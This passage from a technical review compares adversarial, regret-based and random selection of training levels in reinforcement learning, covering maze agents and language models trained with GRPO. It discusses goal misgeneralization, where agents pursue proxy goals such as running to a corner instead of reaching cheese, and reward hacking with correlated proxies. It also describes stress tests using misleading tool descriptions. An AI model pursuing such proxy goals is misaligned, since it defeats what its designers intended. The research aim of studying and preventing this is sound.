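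The bound applies to any restriction on the available policies, even one unrelated to what the agent can see. For example, a single fixed controller for very different robots has to compromise between them. This compromise could contribute to over-cautious control, though training can have the same effect. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), a heavier emphasis on disturbed movements improved results under attack but worsened them in normal conditions, possibly because of overfitting.

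### Is the guarantee worth the loss?

A defender of minimax regret can reply that the loss of 0.3 in the door example assumes the designer knows how often the reward is behind each door. If it is behind door A in a fraction $f$ of deployment levels, always opening A earns $f$ on average, while the even mix earns 0.5 whatever $f$ is. If the designer estimates 80 percent and the true figure is 20, the mix earns 0.3 more. The mix therefore gives up some average reward when the estimate is right in exchange for protection when it is wrong. Average reward also doesn't show how failures are distributed among users. If the reward is always behind door B for some users, a policy that always opens A fails them every time.

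Economists have taken this reply seriously. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for recommending treatments and public programmes, focuses on the minimax approach because it has been the most widely used in theoretical work on the subject since Manski (2004). That literature usually applies it to expected regret. Designers of learning systems often face similar ignorance, since the true distribution of levels is rarely known in practice (*DRED*, 2024). This is a problem for broad training too. For example, if a designer randomly places the reward behind each door equally often, the policy has no reason to prefer door A.

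But complete ignorance of how common the levels are is also rare, and a little knowledge can remove the need to hedge. If the designer knows only that A is more common than B, always opening A beats the even mix on average. A less certain designer can have the adversary choose among plausible frequencies instead of individual levels. Suppose A's frequency $f$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss opens A 75 percent of the time and is never more than 0.15 below the best average return for the true frequency, while the even mix could be 0.3 below it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for choosing treatments, where the minimax-regret rule randomises when the treatment might either help or harm and makes a definite choice when the data show which it does.

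The argument for training on hard levels as insurance doesn't justify stalled learning on the others. Failing to learn the ordinary mazes gives no extra protection, even if the designer doesn't know how often either kind of maze will appear.

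## Can broad training miss rare levels that matter?

A level that turns up once in a thousand draws barely affects average return, so training on random levels does little to correct a policy's mistakes on it. Those mistakes usually do little harm in deployment too, unless the level is one that shows which goal the policy has learned to pursue. Such levels are the strongest argument for letting an adversary choose the training set.

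A mouse might be rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the cheese and one that has learned to go to the corner behave alike and earn the same reward. If the cheese is moved to the middle, the second mouse still finds its way to the corner, which is now empty. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its skills in new levels but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

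Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, distinguish this failure from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. The mouse's reward was correct in every maze. The failure also differs from getting lost or falling over, and more skill can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of its surroundings. A better model normally helps such a policy cope with new situations, but if the policy's goal is wrong, a better model also helps it pursue that goal more competently.

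### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses a misplaced coin to illustrate how an AI system can acquire goals its developers didn't intend.

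CoinRun's varied levels made the agent good at running through them, but none of that variety helped it learn whether the reward came from the coin or from reaching the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much less likely to run to the end without getting the coin, and larger shares reduced this failure further.

In a maze version, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around one corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the reward perfectly. A few exceptions in training are therefore not always enough to stop an agent from relying on an imperfect cue.

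### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the problem precise enough to compare training objectives. Call the intended goal the true goal and the one that coincides with it the proxy goal. Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the policy's return on level $\theta$ under the true goal, $\tilde U_\theta(\pi)$ its return under the proxy goal, and $U^*_\theta$ the best return under the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

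$$\arg\max_\pi \tilde U_\theta(\pi)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_\pi U_\theta(\pi).$$

Training on such a level can never count against a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. A level is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than $C$ under the true goal:

$$\text{there is a }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\tilde U_\theta(\pi')\ \text{ with }\ U_\theta(\pi)<U^*_\theta-C.$$

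A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, while one with reachable cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner and stay there. If walls seal off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, since every policy gets zero reward.

The definitions require only that a policy devoted to the proxy goal could lose reward on a level for that level to distinguish the two goals. A level can qualify even if some policy satisfies both goals, for instance when the mouse can pick up the cheese on its way to the corner.

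### What a small training error permits

Let returns range from 0 to 1. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing by a margin $C$ and the rest are non-distinguishing, while a larger share $\beta$ is distinguishing in deployment. Because training is imperfect, suppose also that the trained policy may fall short of the best value of its objective by up to $\varepsilon$.

The first theorem concerns mean return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average return there. The proof constructs this policy by choosing the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most

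$$\alpha\cdot 1+(1-\alpha)\cdot 0=\alpha\le\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of training mazes, and training gets within 0.02 of the best average return. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within that margin. If the cheese is always away from the corner in deployment, the same mouse could earn nothing.

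The second theorem is the earlier bound for minimax regret, but the irreducible part drops out because the policy can see the whole level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in deployment. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is nearby but off its route. The best possible policy has a regret of 0 in every maze, so the corner-seeker's worst-case regret cannot be within 0.02 of the lowest, however rare such mazes are in training.

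The theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but reaching it is much harder for worst-case regret than for average loss. A worst-case regret of 0.02 requires a nearly perfect result on every level. To guarantee an average regret of 0.02 on the rare 1 percent, the average loss would have to be at most 0.0002.

The guarantee also depends on how well the adversary searches. If it gets only within $\delta$ of the highest regret possible against the final policy, the bound at equilibrium becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$. If the adversary never finds the mazes with misplaced cheese, $\delta$ can be close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

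The first theorem is similarly limited. It proves only that a misdirected policy can pass, so experiments are needed to show whether training finds a better one.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on 13-by-13 grids, based on tasks by Langosco and colleagues. The policy sees the whole grid, unlike the agents in most earlier maze experiments. The last column gives the approximate share of levels that had to be distinguishing for domain randomization to learn the true goal.

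| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese usually elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Ten keys and three chests | 10% |

In the third task, a mouse needs one key to open each chest, and it earns reward only for opening chests. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. In a level with ten keys and three chests, collecting every key wastes time because the mouse can use only three.

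The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the finished policies on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with robust replay, which stores and repeats high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran each regret method with an estimated score and an exact one. The estimated score was the highest return recorded on the level minus the policy's current average there. The exact score replaced the recorded maximum with the true one, which a program calculated by finding shortest routes. For keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 collection orders for each level.

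When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training than the shares in the table, domain randomization produced policies that still did well on ordinary levels but went to the corner or dish, or hoarded keys, on distinguishing levels. So the policies had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

In the corner task, both regret methods learned the true goal with a 1 percent share of distinguishing levels, a tenth of what domain randomization needed, and some versions needed even less. ACCEL with the exact score performed well in all three tasks at every positive share tested. At the lowest share, domain randomization would draw roughly 1.6 million levels over 200 million steps, and only about 16 would be distinguishing. ACCEL could turn one maze with misplaced cheese into many more, because its edits moved the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese.

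That choice of edits helped ACCEL, which did worse when the researchers made edited levels revert to the ordinary type at the rate found in the training distribution. Replay with the estimated score was the least robust of the regret methods overall, and every method except ACCEL with the exact score failed at some positive share.

For the corner task, the researchers took one trained policy per setting and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions, keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Policies trained with stronger methods handled more positions, but even some of these failed at certain ones.

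### Would more random training have been enough?

Each run of the regret methods in the two cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because scoring levels requires extra attempts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore gave randomization much more training on the dish task, where it had done best. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1 percent of the training levels, the policy trained with randomization gradually stopped chasing the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret methods had done after 200 million. These runs used only three seeds, but the difference in training is large enough to answer the objection that the regret methods did better on this task only because they used more computing time.

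The exact thresholds of 1 or 10 percent, and CoinRun's 2 percent, are less informative because each is specific to a task and how it is presented to the policy. In the dish task, the policy's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, to deliberately encourage the proxy goal. When the input gave each position once, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret methods.

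The corner task also uses an unusually narrow form of domain randomization. A generator that placed the cheese on any open square would put it in the corner in fewer than 1 percent of mazes, so the proxy goal of going to the corner would earn little reward from the start. Randomization did well when it trained only on mazes that distinguish the proxy goal from the true one. A designer who suspects that the mouse may be learning to go to the corner can place the cheese elsewhere more often.

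Regret-based selection is useful when nobody knows which proxy goals to suspect. The adversary needs no list of proxy goals and no labels for the levels that distinguish them from the intended goal, because it finds those levels by looking for where the policy loses reward. In a complicated task where many features accompany the reward, this is a considerable advantage over varying each suspect feature by hand.

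### Why ACCEL failed with keys and chests

With the estimated score, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests. Its adversary no longer picked distinguishing levels more often than chance, as it had in the other cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the recorded maximum. Chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the mouse is unlikely to get a high return there by luck, and the recorded maximum stays below the return it could have achieved.

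Suppose a mouse that hoards keys always opens one of the three chests in a distinguishing level. Ignoring discounting, its recorded maximum and its average are both 1, so the estimated regret, which is the difference between them, is 0. The true regret is 2. In an ordinary level with three keys, the mouse sometimes opens three chests and averages 2.5, so the estimate is 0.5, which is correct. The program therefore gives priority to the ordinary level, where the mouse has much less to gain.

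ACCEL then makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly prioritizes, which may be why it did even worse than replay. Editing levels helped ACCEL when its score was exact, but made the errors more damaging when the score was poor.

Scores based on a value network could also miss levels that reveal that an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the value network predicted a high return at the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. An agent that reaches an empty end wall after such a prediction does worse than expected. Positive value loss counts only results that are better than expected, so it could give this level a score near zero.

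Learnability has a similar weakness, although it did well in the navigation experiments. If a mouse always runs past the cheese on a level, its success rate p is 0, so the level's learnability score, p(1-p), is also 0. Early in training, when the mouse still wanders, it would sometimes find the cheese, and the level would score higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization, so its success elsewhere is weak evidence about this problem.

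### Which goal a policy learns first

If several goals fit the training levels, the learning algorithm's tendencies determine which one the policy learns. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed this process in another cheese maze. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of training episodes and anywhere on the grid in the others. The policy first moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only later in training.

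Regret fell sharply at each change of behavior, while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues had predicted this order from a theory of idealized learning, in which simple policies with high regret come before complex ones with low regret. So going to the corner was a natural early stage even when most levels contradicted it. With a distinguishing share of 1 percent, moving on to the final stage would raise average return by at most 0.01, so training could plausibly end before then.

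An agent can also keep an early goal after the training that produced it ends. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to fetch colored shapes in small mazes. Twelve trained on one kind of object, and the other 96 trained on one kind and then a second. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

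In about 90 percent of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. Agents still favored features of the first target after the second stage, even if the second target lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second target's new feature much less. For a similar reason, a mouse that already gets its reward by going to the corner may be slow to start pursuing cheese.

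Which feature an agent will follow is hard to predict. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on color. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

If goals learned early in training persist, it would be better to find the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy before the policy settles on the proxy. That would be a reason to start adversarial selection sooner than an easy-first curriculum would. But Brown and Young did not test adversarial selection, and their second stage changed the reward itself, so the benefit of starting early is still a guess.

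### Levels that cap the return

The argument for selecting high-regret levels doesn't extend to selecting the levels with the lowest return, even though a corner-seeking mouse scores badly when the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy can be optimal by maximin, meaning that it maximizes its lowest return across levels, and still score no higher on other levels than the best return achievable on the hardest ones. If the set includes one unsolvable maze, even a mouse that never looks for cheese is optimal by this criterion.

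The researchers also ran replay and ACCEL with low return as the score. In the corner task, for most training distributions, around 80 percent of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of random mazes with the cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because of the same lack of reward that had ruined the hopper's training.

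### What the training levels must contain

No selection rule can use a level that training never reaches. If the cheese is in the corner in every available maze, the two goals have the same best behavior in all of them, so changing how often each maze appears can't distinguish the goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict sharply elsewhere, a training process that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training can return one that pursues the wrong goal. The agent that had seen only yellow lines had this problem, since nothing in its training showed whether color or shape earned the reward.

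Editing can sometimes supply the missing levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese anywhere, it filled its store with distinguishing levels even though the original training distribution contained none, and the policy learned the true goal. But someone had to make the cheese's position editable, and a designer who hadn't thought of that might have allowed edits only to the walls.

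The reward must also be correct on rare levels, because a method that amplifies rare correct signals amplifies rare errors just as readily. Designers are least likely to have checked the reward on these levels. If a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching the dish in one maze out of a thousand, it would probably have little effect under domain randomization, since it hardly changes the average reward. But a mouse that goes for the cheese would have high regret in those mazes according to the faulty reward, so a regret-maximizing adversary would select them and train the mouse to prefer the dish there.

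One response is to let the adversary vary the reward as well. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the written reward is imperfect but has a known correlation with the true one in the situations that a reference policy visits. They then look for the policy with the best return under the worst reward function $R$ in the set $\mathcal R$ that fits this assumption:

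$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

In five test environments, this method gave better worst-case returns than an earlier one that relied on a single written reward. However, the correlation does not limit rewards in situations the reference policy never visits, so the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad. The trained policy is therefore safest when it behaves much like the reference policy. If the reference mouse has only gone to the corner, this method discourages the new mouse from exploring the rest of the maze, which it would have to do to find the cheese.

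## Does the same hold for language models trained on problems of varying difficulty?

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and using software tools. The policy is the language model, a level is one problem or tool-use task, and an attempt is one complete answer. A program checks each answer against a reference answer or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

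The best achievable return is 1 on every sound problem with a correct reference answer, so the problems with the lowest return usually also have the highest regret. An adversary that selected for low return or high regret would choose problems the model never solves, and the model learns nothing from those under the usual training algorithm.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most research on this question uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes several answers, often eight, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average. If answer $i$ earns $r_i$ and the average is $\bar r$, the answer's advantage is

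$$A_i=r_i-\bar r.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A maze with a sealed goal has this effect too, but in GRPO the signal can also vanish on a solvable problem through bad luck. If the model's success rate is $p$ and it writes $n$ answers, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one right and one wrong answer, is

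$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate | Mixed group, 8 answers | Mixed group, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

At a success rate of 0.01, a group of eight answers includes both right and wrong ones only about one time in thirteen. Writing 64 answers raises the chance to almost half but takes eight times as much compute. Extra answers don't help if the success rate is zero, and problems with success rates at or near zero are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters solved fewer than half the problems in a large mathematics set, even with 32 attempts at each.

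### Problems the model solves about half the time

The obvious response is to choose problems that usually give mixed groups. Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, derived a score for this from the advantages. If a share $p$ of a group's answers is correct, the average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

which is the learnability score that worked well in mazes.

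The derivation applies to GRPO in the form above. Many versions also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38, so a rare success counts for much more than it would without the division. The main reason to prefer a success rate of 0.5 is then the higher chance of a mixed group. For groups of eight, that chance falls fairly slowly, to 57 percent at a success rate of 0.1. The argument against problems that the model never solves holds in both versions, but the argument for aiming at exactly one half is weaker with the division.

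Fatemi tested the score by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 mathematics problems, more than 60 percent of which the model could rarely or never solve. At each step, the program picked the four problems with the highest scores, except for one batch in eight, which it drew at random. It set aside problems that the model always or never solved. Every ten steps, it retested one solved problem and three unsolved ones, so a problem could return to training if the model had forgotten how to solve it or had since learned to.

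Prioritized selection outperformed uniform sampling on two sets of test problems for almost the whole run. But the run lasted only 250 steps, in which uniform sampling went through the 1,000 problems exactly once. The result is evidence of faster early learning, and Fatemi presents it as a proof of concept.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, also measured final accuracy. They compared a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on randomly chosen problems with models trained on problems that had an estimated failure rate of 0.5, and tried six ways of estimating that rate. Most of the six methods reached a given accuracy sooner than random selection did, but final accuracy on 500 competition problems was only slightly higher, at 67.9 to 69.8 percent against 67.4. On the hardest of the test's five difficulty levels, the six methods scored between 43.3 and 49.0 percent,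 and random selection scored 45.5.

Poor estimates don't seem to explain the small gains. The five existing methods missed the measured failure rate by more than 0.25 on average, and they got worse after about 40 steps as the model changed. The team's own method, which reuses old answers but gives more weight to those the current model would be likely to write, estimates the rate more accurately. Yet the model trained with it reached a final accuracy of 69.8 percent, no better than with a method that asks the model how hard each problem is.

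The full DARE method therefore changes the training as well as the selection. The model writes four answers to each easy problem, and long correct answers earn slightly less. It writes sixteen to each hard problem, some with an earlier successful solution as a hint, and long wrong answers earn a small bonus. Accuracy on the 500 problems rose to 72.6 percent, and accuracy on the hardest level rose from 45.5 to 53.6 percent. Accuracy on the easiest level fell slightly, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent.

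It is hard to tell which change produced this gain. In the published settings, a problem with an estimated failure rate $d$ has a selection weight proportional to $[d(1-d)]^{50}$. The special treatment of hard problems starts at a failure rate of 0.8, where the weight is about one five-billionth of the weight at 0.5, so the program would almost never choose a problem hard enough to receive it. A separate comparison of the components doesn't settle the question either, because its baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model has the same scores on three tests as the baseline for the smaller model.

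### New problems aimed at weaknesses

Selecting problems of intermediate difficulty has improved final performance more when it also brought in new problems. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model on an ordinary problem set and records the problems it fails to learn, those where its success rate never reaches 50 percent and is falling. A larger model identifies the concepts behind these failures, such as distances in three-dimensional space, and writes new problems that combine them. *SwS* keeps the new problems that the trained model solves 25 to 75 percent of the time, adds 40,000 of them to the original set, and continues training.

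The filter removes problems that would rarely give a mixed group, and it also catches faulty ones. For example, the model never produced the supposed answer to a generated problem that placed D at the midpoint of side BC of a triangle and then stated that BD was 3 longer than DC.

Liang and colleagues compared the result with the same number of extra training steps on the original problems. The average score over eight tests was higher by 2.5 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.0 points for one with 7 billion, and 7.7 points for one with 32 billion. These averages use a single attempt at each problem, and two of the tests have only 30 problems each. Liang and colleagues also report scores averaged over 32 attempts on those two tests, and using these reduces the gain to about 8.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 4.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

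These gains are in final performance, but they come from comparing training on thousands of new problems with more practice on old ones. In another experiment, which better isolates the effect of selection, Liang and colleagues added 40,000 existing problems to the training set, chosen either at random or for their similarity to problems the model had failed. The similar problems led to higher accuracy. The model soon solved many of the random ones every time, after which it learned nothing from them under GRPO.

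The best difficulty also depended on how long training lasted. In one comparison, Liang and colleagues added only synthetic problems that the model had solved in five to seven of eight attempts, three to five, or one to four. The easiest set gave the fastest early improvement and then stopped helping, while the hardest set kept helping for longest, so a short experiment would have favoured the easy set. This doesn't contradict the case for intermediate difficulty, because the researchers had measured success rates only once, before this stage of training. A problem that the model first solved once in eight attempts would have moved towards intermediate difficulty as the model improved.

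### The hardest coding problems, with many more attempts

*DRIVE* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on problems much harder than the middle of the range. It starts with a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's solutions. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model trains on about 9,000 programming problems and writes eight answers to each. The second stage uses the 72 hardest of 175 problems with thorough test cases, then the 50 hardest, and finally the 25 hardest. In this stage, the model writes 64 to 80 answers to each problem.

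The table shows the percentage of test problems that the model solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts. The LeetCode and Codeforces problems come from programming contests held after the team collected its training data, and the Codeforces problems are harder.

| Reinforcement learning | LiveCodeBench (166 problems) | LeetCode (32) | Codeforces (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
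| Broad set of 9,000 only | 67.6 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| All 175 problems only | 50.6 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Hardest problems only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| Broad set, then hardest problems | 69.9 | 65.3 | 18.2 |

Training on the broad set improved the LiveCodeBench score but not the Codeforces score. Adding the hard stage gave the best results on all three tests, so there is no sign that the full method harms performance on easier problems. Training without the broad stage lowered the LeetCode score below its starting point, though by less than one problem out of 32. The Codeforces gain is also small in absolute terms, about two more problems out of 33.

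Adding 109 more hard problems to the second stage improved every score again, to 71.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, 67.8 on LeetCode and 18.8 on Codeforces. On a larger internal model, the broad stage alone reduced the Codeforces score from 15.5 to 12.3 percent, and the hard stage then raised it to 19.4.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the collapse with all 175 problems that easy problems dilute the signal and can destabilise training. However, the runs differed in more than their problems, since the run on all 175 used the first stage's shorter answer limit, while the hard stage allowed longer answers and many more of them. The results support combining a broad start, a hard finish and a large number of attempts, but they don't show how much selecting hard problems contributed.

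In a smaller experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on just four problems, with eight answers to each. In 60 steps, its success rate rose from 15.6 and 22 percent to about 80 percent on two of the problems, rose from 12 to 36.7 percent on the third, and stayed at 12.5 percent on the fourth. The last two problems started with nearly the same learnability, about 0.11, so a score based on success rate couldn't have predicted which one the model would learn. In separate runs on a single problem, the model learned faster when it wrote more answers, which suggests why the extra attempts may matter.

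### Partial solutions to unsolved problems

More attempts can't help with a problem that the model never solves. POPE, Qu and colleagues' method, gives the model part of the solution, which is like starting the agent partway through the maze.

Qu and colleagues collected problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they take a human-written solution and look for the shortest opening section from which the model can reach the right answer at least once. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. It uses the human text only as a starting point for its own answers and is never trained to reproduce it.

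This works only if what the model learns when given a partial solution carries over to solving the problem without one. Qu and colleagues think it carries over because the model often goes back over earlier steps as it reasons, so it practises from points it could also reach alone. To test this, they told the model to continue from the partial solution without restating it. The model then solved more problems when given a partial solution, but fewer without one.

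The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved in a single attempt. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students, and HMMT is harder.

| Training set | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.6 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| 256 hard problems | 13.6 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| 256 hard problems, with partial solutions | 15.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
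| 256 hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 256 hard problems with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy ones | 14.0 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Training only on hard problems raised the model's AIME score by just 1.5 points, while adding 1,000 easy problems raised it by almost 14. So the narrow focus didn't hurt the model on easier problems, but it missed a larger gain there. The broad mixture with partial solutions had the best score in both competitions.

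Without partial solutions, adding 1,000 easy problems cut success on the hard training problems from 13.6 to 2.2 percent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward and makes little progress on the rest. The hard problems made up only about a fifth of that mixture, which may account for part of the fall, but success was still only 8.2 percent with equal numbers of hard and easy problems. In an experiment with just two problems, adding an unrelated easy one made the model much slower to learn the hard one. Partial solutions prevented most of this harm because the hard problems then gave a training signal from the start.

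Other ways of getting a signal from hard problems did not work. A bonus for less predictable answers made the model's output increasingly random without helping it solve more problems. Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right did not help, since there were still no correct attempts to reward. When Qu and colleagues trained the model to imitate the full human solutions, it solved only 2.0 percent of the hard problems, and its AIME score fell to 33.9 percent.

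Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, give a model part of a human solution as a hint before reinforcement learning begins, and the model writes its own full solution. It then trains to imitate its correct solutions, including those it found without hints. Reinforcement learning was then faster and levelled off at a higher accuracy on all three competition tests than without this preparation. Training beforehand only on solutions found without hints also sped up early progress, but final accuracy was lower on every test than with hints. Imitating the human solutions directly again did much worse.

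Both methods need a worked solution for each hard problem and a model that can use it. Both experiments used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, so their results are weak evidence of how much hints would help a stronger model whose unsolved problems are also hard for people.

### Giving the worst group more weight

The methods above change which problems the model practises, or how it practises them, while still aiming for high average success. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, build a worst case into the objective. They sort problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them in at least one of eight attempts. If $L_b(\theta)$ is the average training loss on group $b$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $q_b$ is the weight on that group, the objective is

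$$\min_\theta\;\max_q\;\sum_b q_b\,L_b(\theta).$$

An adversary raises the weight of groups with a high loss, and the model trains on the reweighted problems. The weights depend on the average loss within a group, so a small group of difficult problems can count as much as a large group of easy ones. Problems move between groups during training as the model's success rates change.

Panaganti and colleagues tested this on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of test problems that the models solved at least once in eight attempts was 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 percent higher, respectively, than with ordinary GRPO. These are relative increases, so a rise from 50 to 55 percent would count as 10 percent. Coverage clearly improved, but these figures don't show how reliably the models solve a problem in a single attempt, or whether the worst group gained more than the others.

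The objective also differs from maximin return because its loss comes from GRPO's advantages, which are all zero when every answer to a problem fails. Such a problem adds nothing to the loss except a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the adversary gains little by concentrating on impossible problems. In the experiments, the adversary's weight moved towards problems at the edge of the model's ability and shifted as the model improved, much as it would under selection for learnability.

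Panaganti and colleagues also tried varying the number of answers per problem instead of the problems' weights. This version uses fewer answers for problems the model has mastered and more for problems with uncertain outcomes, while keeping the average number per problem the same. It did about as well, with relative gains of 10.6, 10.6 and 9.2 percent, so weighting the problems adversarially is not the only way to get this improvement.

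### Randomized disturbances for a model that uses tools

For a language model that calls software tools, a level includes the conditions around the task as well as the task itself. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has 199 tasks in which the model has to call the right tool with the right inputs, and adds 22 kinds of disturbance based on documented failures. Some change the text the model reads, for example by adding typos to a request. Others add decoy tools or give tools misleading names and descriptions. The remaining six are run-time errors, such as a message that the model's first call has timed out, after which the model has to try again.

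Zhou and colleagues used domain randomization to train a model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 tasks, each with a disturbance drawn uniformly from the 16 kinds that involve no run-time error. They compared it with a public model trained the same way on undisturbed tasks.

Both models had about the same accuracy on undisturbed tasks, at 64.3 and 63.8 percent. But the randomized model also reached about 41 percent on tasks with run-time errors, which were absent from its training, compared with 32 percent for the other model. This improvement closed about 27 percent of the gap between accuracy with and without the errors.

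Randomization seems to have helped mainly by making the model less likely to give up. The model without randomization failed 808 of the run-time tests, and in 380 of them it gave up without calling a tool again. The randomized model failed 702 and gave up in about 240, though it made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428.

A second experiment also found transfer between kinds of disturbance. A model trained with typos, rewordings and decoy tools, but no misleading names or descriptions, scored 23.0 percent on tasks with misleading ones, compared with 18.8 percent for the model without randomization. Including misleading names and descriptions in a training set of the same size raised the score to 30.3 percent. Training on only the other disturbances therefore gave a little over a third of that gain.

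Randomization didn't help with decoy tools, which lowered accuracy as much as before even though the model had trained with them. Zhou and colleagues also compared broad training only with undisturbed training, not with training in which an adversary chooses the most harmful disturbances. The experiment therefore supports adding variety, but it doesn't show that uniform variety beats a focus on the worst disturbances. It also used a single small model and tasks that end after one request.

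### When every answer gives feedback

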